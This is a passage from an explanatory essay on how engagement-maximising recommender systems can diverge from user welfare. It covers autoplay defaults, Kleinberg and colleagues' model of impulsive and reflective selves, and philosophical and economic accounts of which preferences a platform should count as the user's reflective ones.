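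Perales's objections weaken the report as evidence about autoplay in particular. An association between heavy internet use and poor sleep can't show what a five-second countdown contributes, and neither can a panel's agreement. The Netflix experiment is much smaller than the literature behind either report, but it isolates the effect of autoplay.

The problem with the training signal doesn't depend on whether autoplay causes addiction, though much of the public argument is about addiction. In February, the European Commission named autoplay and infinite scroll in a preliminary finding against TikTok's "addictive design" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, objects that no clinical evidence shows that such features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with attention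 and engagement. He may be right about the clinical evidence. But the viewer who lets an item worth −0.1 play has no disorder, and the system still logs her view as a positive.

### The case for autoplay, and the people who leave it on

Autoplay is convenient for people who want the next item. In the table of four items, it leaves the viewer better off whenever the item is worth more than 0, which may be nearly always for someone halfway through a series. About half of the participants who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on after the study. One liked not having to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote. Participants in the earlier Netflix study mostly watched to escape boredom, exhaustion or low spirits, and people in that state may be glad to hand over the decision, which can itself be a considered choice.

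A viewer who leaves autoplay on does not necessarily want it, though defenders can also argue that anyone who dislikes it is free to switch it off. That argument applies revealed preference to the setting, so the same derivation limits it. If switching autoplay off takes effort *s*, a viewer who leaves it on shows only that she expects to gain less than *s* from the change. On Netflix at the time of the study, *s* was larger than it needed to be, because the setting, introduced in 2020, was on the website's account page, while 92% of the participants usually watched on a smart TV. Suppose that finding the setting takes 2 units of effort and that autoplay makes each evening worse by 0.1 of the same units. The benefit of switching it off matches the effort after twenty evenings, but on any particular evening it is easier to leave it on. A viewer who doesn't know the setting exists reveals nothing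 about whether she wants autoplay by leaving it on.

Research on defaults gives good reason to expect this inertia even when a setting is easy to change. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to become donors, compared with 82% who remained donors when donating was the default and 79% who chose to donate when they had to choose without a default. Someone who saw only the 58% who stayed with "no" would have badly misjudged what people choose when both answers take the same effort.

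The Netflix study contains similar evidence. None of the participants had ever turned autoplay off, because Schaffner and colleagues excluded anyone who had. Yet before the experiment began, 62% of them disagreed with a statement that they liked content to play automatically. About a third of the group that turned autoplay off during the experiment planned to leave it off. One participant had begun to count episodes, because pressing the button a third time meant starting a third episode.

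Inertia affects these answers too. Autoplay was now off, so only restoring it took effort. By the reasoning above, the half who planned to restore it gave stronger evidence of what they wanted. But planning to restore it is easier than doing it, and one of them explained, "I like putting things back like they were". A fairer test would ask new subscribers to choose, with neither option preselected.

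## When does more engagement leave users worse off?

The viewer in the autoplay example never acted against her own wishes, but people also describe carrying on when they want to stop. *SwitchTube* (2026), a study of a YouTube app with interchangeable interfaces, cites research in which people reconstructed their day and reported failing to resist media use 76% of the time, the highest failure rate of any temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of this experience that can be used to work out whether a longer session means a happier or less happy user.

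### Two selves and one feed

A user goes through a feed one item at a time. The model divides her into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. With probability *p*, an item hooks the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".

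After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Each item is worth *v* to her on average until she has had enough, and nothing after that. Every item, wanted or not, takes up time that would have been worth *W* to her elsewhere.

She wants the first item for certain, the second with probability *q*, the third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of items she wants is therefore 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*), and each leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. When she has had enough, she leaves at once unless the last item hooked the impulsive self. That happens with probability *p*, and each unwanted item can hook her again with the same probability. The expected number of unwanted items is *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*), and each costs her *W*. Adding the two parts together gives:

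expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self knows that the unwanted part is coming and doesn't open the app if her expected utility is negative.

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
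|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (she quits) |

An A/B test of a change that raised *p* from 0 to 0.8 would show sessions 80% longer but not the 80% fall in utility. If the company kept making such changes, sessions would keep getting longer until the user abruptly quit, so her longest sessions would come just before she left. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the most active users.

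Now suppose the company finds content that holds the user's interest for longer without hooking her, so that *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.9. Her sessions again average ten items, but she wants all ten and her utility is 10. The company can't use average session length to distinguish her from the user who is about to quit.

The full distribution of session lengths would distinguish these two users, but it can't distinguish every pair, because swapping *p* and *q* leaves it unchanged. If *v* = 4, a user with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8 gains an average of 14 per visit, while a user with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5 gains 2. Both users' sessions average six items and follow the same distribution, so a platform couldn't tell the users apart by session length, however many sessions it recorded.

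### The content manifold

A platform changes *p*, *q* and *v* indirectly, by adjusting things it can measure, such as the topics in a feed or the length of the videos. Each adjustment may move all three hidden numbers at once. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations that the available content can produce the content manifold. The items people consume most are also good for them if the manifold is like salad, but are mainly the most moreish ones if it is like junk food.

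Many manifolds are probably mixed. Livelier editing, for example, might make videos both harder to leave and more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, with *W* and *q* as before:

| *p* | *v* | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.64 | 9 | 4.2 |
| 0.896 | 2.72 | 13.6 | 0 |

Engagement and utility rise together until *p* reaches 0.5, after which utility falls while session length keeps rising. If *v* rises by *a* for each unit of *p*, the turning point is at *p* = 1 − √(*W*(1 − *q*)/*a*), which here is 1 − √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5. A company may therefore have good evidence that its early gains in engagement made users happier and still be wrong to expect the same of the next gain.

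Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than other available content, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second can happen even to someone with no impulsive self. For example, a short tutorial series with *p* = 0, *q* = 0.8 and *v* = 2 gives her five videos and a utility of 5, while a padded version with *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.3 gives her ten videos and a utility of 3. She watches all ten deliberately because she hasn't yet learned what she came for.

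They also show that engagement is a safe guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose *p* never exceeds 0.1, *v* always stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best content for the user produces sessions of five items. Maximising engagement then lowers the user's utility by at most 0.73, out of a possible total of about 5. If *p* can go as high as 0.5, the bound on the loss rises to 2.55. A site with only calculus tutorials could plausibly meet the stricter condition, but a general video platform would have trouble doing so.

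The interface affects these numbers too. Autoplay raises *p* because it removes a moment at which the reflective self might have taken over. A longer list of thumbnails gives the reflective self better options but makes her less likely to be the one choosing. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of hooking the user, at least one of five will do so 41% of the time, and at least one of twenty 88% of the time. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the number of options that maximises engagement is usually higher than the number that is best for the user. They also construct an exception, in which the user protects herself by becoming choosier as the list grows.

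### Where the model is too simple

Some platforms let users add break reminders to their feeds. In the model, a reminder is an item with no moreishness and no value that leaves the user's appetite for content unchanged. If one item in ten is a reminder, the user responds to the averages of the whole feed. When the other items have *p* = 0.8 (and *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, as before), the model predicts that reminders shorten sessions from 9 items to 8.1 and raise utility from 1 to 1.9. When the other items have *p* = 0, reminders only lower the feed's average value, and utility falls from 5 to 4.4.

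*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which videos encouraging people to go to sleep increased late-night use. A large short-video platform boosted these videos, which featured celebrities, between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang attribute this to the recommender having shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. In their account, the campaign supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity content.

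The model simplifies the experiment in two ways. It treats the reminder as a dull item, although the reminder featured a celebrity, and it keeps the feed the same, although a real feed changes in response to what the user does. Luo and colleagues describe the result as a correction toward users' true preferences, but their evidence is that people watched more, and a higher *p* could equally explain the extra viewing in the middle of the night.

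Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that each item's appeal is independent of the items before it. This is unrealistic, since a tenth dance video is rarely as appealing as the first. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), which analyses large-scale user data, identifies similarity between videos as a main cause of fatigue. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines as she keeps consuming. The objection weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' argument only to a limited extent, because they also worked out a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and the user behaves in much the same way.

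A more important limitation is that the model leaves out habit. In the model, how much a user scrolled yesterday has no effect on today's visit. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report on an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's. Using less now therefore makes it easier to use less later, and presumably the reverse is also true. If so, a design that raises *p* for a month may leave people with a higher *p* after the company withdraws it.

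Allcott and colleagues use this experiment and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' social media use. The share varied widely between people. If we treat that 31% as unwanted items and keep *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, then *p* is about 0.69 and utility is 2.75, compared with 5 without the impulsive self. The value of *v* is invented, so this is only an illustration, but the result is consistent with their point that people can overuse a product and still be better off with it.

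Habit also weakens the model's assumption that people leave when a platform stops being worth their time. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (2026), Livella, Bolis and colleagues simulated users who combine planning with learned habits. When the recommender maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly settled into compulsive use, while those who found most of it non-addictive gradually left. Few settled into moderate use. The simulated environment was simple, but the results show how a platform could end up keeping mainly the people it harms most.

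People may also stay because they misjudge themselves. In the model, the reflective self predicts her own lapses accurately, but Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2022 journal article on the 2020 experiment, also titled *Digital Addiction*, found that people are inattentive to habit formation and only partly aware of their self-control problems. A user who believes that *p* is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects a utility of 4 but gets a session of fourteen items and a utility of −4. She might learn from a few evenings like this, but until she does, her utility can fall below zero.

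The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, though someone may later be glad they spent an unplanned evening watching videos.

### Mistaken inference and misaligned incentives

The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has no profit motive and makes mistakes only because it misreads users' behaviour. They point out that a browser plug-in designed only to help a user would make the same mistake if it re-ranked her feed using only her activity.

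*Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (2025) makes the more familiar charge that companies know of safer recommenders, such as chronological feeds and feeds that users can control, but find them less profitable. This charge doesn't depend on users having weak self-control. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) analyses a perfectly rational person who uses information to make decisions and can process only a limited amount at a time. A provider that maximises her attention leaves her no better off than if she had received no information, and with more extreme beliefs than if she had chosen the information herself.

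In the worked example with *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, mistaken inference and the pursuit of profit both lead a platform to *p* = 5/6. A well-meaning platform raises *p* for as long as sessions get longer, loses the user when *p* passes 5/6, and then retreats. A platform that knew all three numbers and earned money from every item would go straight to 5/6. An outsider would see ten-item sessions in both cases.

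A company that made its users worse off because it misread the data will reverse the change once it learns of the harm, even if the change was profitable, so better measures of welfare will fix the problem. A company pursuing profit will keep the change, and better measures may help it work out how far it can push users before they leave. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* presents a simulator of addictive use as a tool for regulators and for platforms that want to reduce harm, but it also suggests that companies could use the simulator to retain adult users without pushing them to burnout.

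Mistaken inference can explain why sincere product teams, even non-profit ones, build feeds that people regret using, and why they are surprised when many users suddenly leave. It can't explain why a company would keep a feature after its own research had shown that the feature harms users. The profit motive easily explains that decision, but it explains less well why companies choose designs that drive away customers they would have liked to keep. Both can influence the same company, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even people who blame profit need a model of behaviour to decide which practices to regulate.

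Whether engagement harms users also depends on the incentives of creators and rival platforms. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) describes creators who can attract clicks with misleading titles, which take little effort, or with better content, which takes more. Both raise a creator's score on the platform's metric. Creators who use more tricks also tend to put more effort into quality, so a clickbait title doesn't necessarily mean the video is bad. Competition for profit can even help users. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a platform whose rival switches to very addictive content, which lengthens the rival's sessions but puts people off starting new ones. The first platform may respond by showing fewer advertisements.

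### Later models of temptation

Later researchers have kept the conflict between impulse and reflection but changed other parts of the model. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, object that Kleinberg's user either keeps coming or quits completely. In their model, how often she visits rises and falls with her past experience. Impulse brings her back for a short while and real value for much longer, so a platform could use return visits to estimate the two separately. Their model leaves out long-term addiction, in which people would keep returning out of impulse rather than for real value.

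Kleinberg's model concerns how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask instead what they pick. Each option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and the options always include something outside the platform. This example, with invented values, gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75:

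| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long historical film | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Good comedy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prank video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Another app (outside option) | 2 | 5 | 4.25 |

If the platform recommends only the film, the user goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 2. If it recommends only the comedy, she watches it and gets 5. If it then adds the prank video to the list, she watches that instead and gets 1. The extra recommendation leaves her worse off, which couldn't happen to a user who always picks what is best for her, because she would ignore it.

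Recommending the most worthwhile item can also fail, because the user may not watch it. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first rental from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a fifteen-hour flight, where the alternatives were poor. In the model, the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user will do something else. When the alternative is more enriching than anything on the platform, as it may be for a student with an exam the next day, the best recommendation is something dull or nothing at all. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* applies a similar principle to outings, with a recommender that can make no suggestion unless a trip is likely enough to be worth the travel.

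Anwar and colleagues tested their strategy on 1,000 simulated users, and it outperformed recommenders based on clicks, ratings, pure temptation and pure enrichment. This was nearly guaranteed when the platform knew everything about its users except their outside options, because the researchers had already proved the strategy optimal for users who choose in this way. More encouragingly, the strategy still performed best when the platform had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past choices and ratings. When the platform's content was better for people than their outside options, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it kept users away from something worse. A further test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website. That data doesn't record what people chose from a list, so the researchers had to simulate the choices, and they assumed that temptation had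 no influence on the ratings.

A user might also try to train the recommender by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she would have to look for this to benefit her. In the model, she decides reflectively whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay, and the algorithm maximises engagement. Suppose a tempting item is worth 8 to her and a less tempting one 10, but the algorithm offers the tempting kind by default because most other users are happy with it. If she refuses one tempting item, she gets nothing that time and 10 from each later recommendation. If she accepts, she gets 8 every time. Both strategies total 40 over five recommendations, so refusing is better only if she looks more than five ahead. In general, she must look more than *r*₁/(*r*₁ − *r*₂) recommendations ahead,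 where *r*₁ is the worth of the better item and *r*₂ that of the tempting one.

A user needs the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. If the tempting item is worth 9, she has to look more than ten recommendations ahead to turn it down. A less patient user accepts whatever the algorithm offers, and her behaviour then looks like evidence that she wants it.

Shirali also finds that the burden is lighter if a user can signal disinterest separately with a little extra effort, such as another click. She can then open some of the tempting items and still make clear that she wants something else. If the tempting item is worth 8 and holds her for twice as long as the better one, and the click lowers her payoff by 1, the required horizon drops from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The calculation assumes that she knows what each kind of item is worth to her and that the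 algorithm models her strategy correctly. X's "not interested" button is such a signal, but users can't easily tell how much difference one tap will make.

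## What counts as what a user would endorse on reflection?

In the two-selves model, the reflective self's wishes are the ones that count. Philosophers and economists have offered several reasons why this might be right, and these reasons lead to different conclusions about the same person.

Suppose that for a year a woman has watched two hours of short videos every night and said every morning that it was too much. A company that wanted to do right by her would have to decide how to weigh her viewing against what she says about it.

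### Desires about desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XII* define a first-order desire as a desire for anything other than a desire, a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain desire, and the effective desire as the one a person acts on. A viewer at eleven at night may have two first-order desires, to keep watching and to sleep. If she keeps watching, her desire to watch is the effective one. If she also wishes she would act on her desire to sleep instead, she lacks what Frankfurt calls freedom of the will. A person has that freedom, in a line that Levine quotes in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, if "he is free to want what he wants to want".

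Her morning remark doesn't establish that she wishes she cared less about videos. She may be happy to be someone who loves silly videos, and regret only that she has so little time in the evening. A second-order desire may also come from vanity or a parent's scolding, and then we would have to ask whether she endorses that desire too. Frankfurt was explaining freedom, so using his account to judge welfare requires a further argument. His account also doesn't settle how much viewing she would endorse, because a wish to care less about videos is compatible with watching for half an hour or for ninety minutes.

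### What she would choose if she knew more

Informed-preference accounts appeal to what a person would choose under better conditions. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine this test in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. The conditions of attention and information are easy to apply to the viewer, who may lose track of the time or not know how much the late nights affect her work. Self-control is harder to apply because it means doing what one judges best, so we already have to know which judgement counts as hers, the one she makes at midnight or the one she makes at breakfast.

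Even the effect of information is hard to interpret. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) favour giving extra weight to the choices of people who know a subject well, but warn that a little education often changes nothing. A two-page survey that taught workers about their employer's matching pension contributions did not get them to enrol, although some were turning down free money. So if the app tells the viewer that she has been watching for an hour and she carries on, she may have considered the fact and dismissed it, or she may have barely noticed it.

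The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, sets a more demanding condition. He calls a ranking a "preference" only if the person made it after thinking about everything she considers relevant to the comparison. Few people have compared watching thirty minutes of videos with watching two hours in this way, so by Hausman's definition the viewer may not yet have a preference about how much to watch.

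### Which of her choices to count

Behavioural welfare economics uses people's choices to judge their welfare, but allows that some choices are bad guides. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect what someone picks but that an outside judge should ignore, such as when she decides or which option is the default. In their framework, one option is better for a person than another only if she never picks the other when both are available. They prove that this relation has no cycles, however inconsistent her choices are.

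Suppose the viewer would rank four possible evenings like this:

| When she chooses | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At night, with the feed open | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 4 hours | None |
| In the morning, for that night | 30 minutes | None | 2 hours | 4 hours |

Both rankings put thirty minutes of videos above none and two hours above four. A platform that increased her evening viewing from two hours to four would therefore make her worse off by either ranking. But the rankings disagree about whether thirty minutes is better than two hours, which is the comparison she complains about, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank those two.

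They suggest narrowing such gaps by discarding choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. In one example, someone picks *x* after hearing the alternatives described aloud, but *y* when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should go by the choice of *x*. Their earlier work on drugs uses the same reasoning. It argues that repeated use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards whenever cues linked to the drug are present, so choices made away from those cues are better guides. If a phone on the bedside table had the same effect, we could discard the night ranking, and thirty minutes would win. We would need separate evidence that phones have this effect, because their argument concerns addictive substances.

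Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake more narrowly than people usually do. They count a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options, chose in suspect conditions, and contradicts that choice in sound ones. A viewer who knows exactly how tired she will be and watches anyway has made no mistake by this definition, although they allow in a footnote that being unable to carry out one's intentions may matter too.

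An example from Beshears and colleagues shows how a viewer could understand the consequences of her choice and still contradict herself. Suppose she gives only half weight to anything that isn't immediate. If she stops watching early, she loses fun worth 4 tonight and gains rest worth 6 tomorrow. In the morning both are in the future, so stopping is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and she plans to do it. At night the loss is immediate, so stopping is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and she keeps watching. She can repeat this every day without ever misjudging the fun or the rest. Many economists would favor her morning preference because they regard the extra weight on the present as a bias. Beshears and colleagues make clear that choices alone can't justify this and that it requires a further assumption about what is good for her.

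Beshears and colleagues also list five warning signs that a choice may not reflect someone's interests: the person chose passively, the decision was complex, she had little experience of it, someone was marketing to her, or its good and bad effects came at different times. Several of these apply to a nightly feed. The next video plays without the viewer choosing it, a company that benefits from her watching selects it, and the tiredness comes later. However, she still watches for two hours after a year of learning how it affects her mornings, which suggests that her behaviour does reflect her interests. Beshears and colleagues give more weight to what people do once they have had time to learn, and cite data in which new credit-card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones.

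### The case for trusting the two hours

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy would not find her puzzling. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions usually come from forward-looking choices by people with stable preferences, and they included television among the things people get addicted to. In their model, past consumption builds up a stock, *S*, which fades at a rate δ. In its simplest form:

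change in *S* = current consumption − δ*S*

A good is potentially addictive for someone if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. It is also harmful if consuming more now makes her worse off later. A rational person takes this future harm into account when deciding how much to consume. A rational viewer therefore weighs tomorrow's tiredness and a slightly stronger habit against her enjoyment of another video, and she watches because the video is worth those effects to her.

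Becker and Murphy also have an answer to her morning remark. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefit exceed the short-term loss. On this reading, the viewer wishes stopping were easier, much as people wish rent were lower while continuing to pay it.

The theory can accommodate the viewer's complaints partly because it uses what Becker and Murphy call a weak concept of rationality, under which someone who cares nothing about the future may rationally ignore it. Showing that the viewer is rational in this sense would not show that her evenings are good for her. But the theory does require her to plan consistently, so that she does tonight what she decided this morning. A consistent planner has no use for a lock on her own app, so the theory has trouble explaining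 why a viewer would pay for one.

*Is Addiction "Rational"?* found earlier evidence for the theory very fragile and tested it with cigarette tax increases that American states had passed but not yet brought into force. Smokers cut back once an increase was announced, so they do look ahead. But that result doesn't distinguish Becker and Murphy's smoker from the person in the half-weight example, who also has some reason to cut back before a habit gets more expensive. The difference matters for policy, because if addiction is fully rational, governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm they do to other people.

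Economists have a simpler reason to discount the morning remark, which is that she loses nothing by making it. "Too much" is also the polite thing to say to a colleague about two hours of videos. Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take such statements at face value. At one company they describe, two-thirds of the workers surveyed said they saved too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. The researchers still think self-reports deserve some weight. People also act to impress others, so behaviour can mislead too, and a good theory of the viewer ought to explain both what she does and what she says about it. Statements are better evidence when the speaker has something to lose. Beshears and colleagues mention a business that lets people sign contracts under which they lose money if they break their own resolutions.

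Another worry is who would decide which choices are mistakes. Infante and colleagues compare correcting people's mistakes with a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent overrules the child for the child's own good, but the child isn't mistaken about wanting chocolate. Calling an adult's choice a mistake makes overruling her sound like helping her. The danger is greater when a company with something to sell decides what counts as a mistake.

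Beshears and colleagues say that, if forced to choose, they would take consumer autonomy over government paternalism without hesitation. They accept advice that people are free to ignore, including defaults, but only where different measures of a person's interests agree. The viewer's two rankings agree about the fourth hour, so an app could offer her a default stop before it. The app should not intervene at thirty minutes, because the rankings conflict there.

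### Is there anything underneath?

The accounts so far differ on where to find the viewer's real preference, but most rest on the assumption that there is one. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They call correcting people's choices "preference purification", and argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They say nobody has explained how this inner agent is supposed to reason.

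Infante and colleagues test whether removing a person's errors would stop the way options are presented from affecting his choices. Their example is Joe, a cafeteria customer who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They compare him with an imagined SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also limitless intelligence, complete self-control and perfect information, including how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. If the facts settled how much enjoyment is worth how much health, SuperReasoner would work out what to choose and ignore the food's position. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument that the facts always settle this. Where they don't, SuperReasoner can follow his inclination towards whatever is in front without making an error, so removing Joe's errors would leave his choices as dependent on the counter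 as before.

Even a perfected version of the viewer, who knew how funny the videos are and how tired she will be, might find no fact that makes thirty minutes of watching better than two hours. If so, a range of viewing times would count as what she would endorse on reflection, and a platform that picked one as her preference would be inventing that preference.

This objection has limits, some of which Infante and colleagues point out. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has plainly made a mistake. Clicking a misleading thumbnail is similar, because the viewer wanted the video it advertised and got a different one. Infante and colleagues also accept that a two-part model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. A viewer who has deleted the app four times seems more like that drug user than like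 Joe.

Other philosophers think purification can survive without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rather than procedural rationality, so the standard is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever reasoning produced them. This avoids the implausible psychology. The viewer's attitudes clearly don't fit together, but the standard doesn't tell her which one to give up. She could make them fit by going to bed earlier or by no longer minding the late nights. Replying to Hausman in *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues also accept that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

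### Judging by opportunity

Robert Sugden proposes that we stop looking for the preference a user would endorse on reflection. He argues that it is in each person's interest to have more opportunity, whether or not her choices are consistent. In *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage* (2010), he describes people as responsible agents instead of rational ones. A responsible agent regards whatever preferences she later acts on as her own, even if they aren't the ones she would now like to have. On this view, the viewer is the same continuing person at midnight and at breakfast, and nobody has to decide between her preferences at those two times. A platform serves her well if it gives her good options, such as a feed of comedy, a feed of friends' posts and an easy way to leave.

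Sugden's standard protects the viewer from anyone who claims to know her mind, but it barely addresses her complaint, because she already has the option of stopping. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Schubert (2015) objects that the standard assumes people who are unsure what they will want later refuse to restrict themselves in any way. Many people do want restrictions. A viewer who locks the app at eleven has fewer opportunities at midnight and may be delighted. In his reply to Schubert, Sugden defends the responsible agent as an ideal that he thinks people can reasonably adopt.

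*Taking psychology seriously* calls the standard a step in the right direction but says that people also need the capabilities to take control of what they do. Being able to exit is of limited use to someone who is too tired to do it. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that opportunity comes before welfare and before its components, such as health and the sense of being in control, but he doesn't deny that self-control problems exist. According to the master's thesis *A Critique on Sugden's Use of Self-Control* (2021), he identifies these problems by the same method as Frankfurt, which is hard to reconcile with an agent who owns all of her future preferences.

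### A survey answer, a rule and a considered judgement

People call at least three kinds of evidence "reflective", and the viewer could supply all of them in one week. On Monday morning the app asks whether last night was worth her time, and she taps "no". On Tuesday at lunch she sets a limit that locks the app after thirty minutes. On Sunday she looks at her totals for the month, considers what she did with the extra time during an earlier week when she tried the limit, and concludes that an hour a day is about right, or two on Fridays.

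She answered the survey in a second and named no alternative, so we can't tell whether she would have preferred thirty minutes, ninety or a better set of videos. Her rule is more informative, because it specifies an amount and will require her to give something up when it takes effect. But she made it at lunch, when giving up videos was easy, and it may be stricter than she would want on a bad day. These two answers and her Sunday judgement all differ, even if a platform records each as her reflective preference, and only the Sunday judgement resembles a preference in Hausman's sense.

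Bernheim and Rangel give reasons both for and against trusting choices made at a distance from temptation. Such choices avoid whatever goes wrong when the reward is close, but people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from afar. At seven in the morning, the viewer feels the after-effects of the evening and none of its enjoyment. Asking her whether she trusts her morning or evening self won't settle the matter, because she has to answer at some particular time, and her answer is one more choice made at a distance.

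People's current hunger can affect what they choose to eat even when they choose a week ahead. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Among workers with the same delivery time, those who chose late in the afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch.

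This suggests a way to test the viewer's remark. If tiredness produces it, she should say it less often after a good night's sleep. If she gives a similar answer on a rested Saturday afternoon and at ten in the evening before she picks up the phone, a passing mood probably doesn't explain it. Her view would then deserve weight because it holds up across conditions, and what she says in the morning would have no special authority. Bernheim and Rangel's warning about counting applies here, since a person may think best in a rare condition. The feed could also have shaped even a stable view.

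### What a platform would have to find out

Each standard requires different evidence, and an ordinary viewing log contains very little of it.

| Standard | Evidence about the viewer |
|---|---|
| Second-order desire | Whether she wishes she were less drawn to the videos, asked separately from whether last night was too long |
| Informed preference | How long she watches after seeing her totals and living with shorter evenings for a few weeks |
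| Bernheim and Rangel | What she chooses at different hours, and whether she understands what she is choosing at night |
| Beshears and colleagues | How long a session she picks when she must choose and nothing is preselected, and whether other measures agree |
| Rational addiction | Whether her plans match her evenings, and whether she ever pays to restrict herself |
| Opportunity | Which feeds, limits and exits she has, with no need to know her preferences |

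An app could learn a good deal about whether a user understands what she is choosing by asking her, as she opens it, how long she expects to stay. If she says thirty minutes every night and watches for two hours, she is misjudging her own behavior, and there is a case for discarding her choice to keep watching. If she says two hours and is right, that case largely disappears, and anyone who wants the app to encourage her to stop sooner needs a different argument.

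## How far apart are behaviour and stated wishes in practice?

The most direct way to measure the gap is to collect the posts that a ranking algorithm picks for someone and ask whether that person wants to see posts like them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered the page while it recorded the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed. The researchers also fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts the person followed, as Twitter's chronological feed would have listed them. Each person then rated both sets of posts in one shuffled list.

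Participants judged the emotions of a post's author, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The researchers scored the last answer as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no".

| What readers reported | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect of ranking, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 is "not at all") | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
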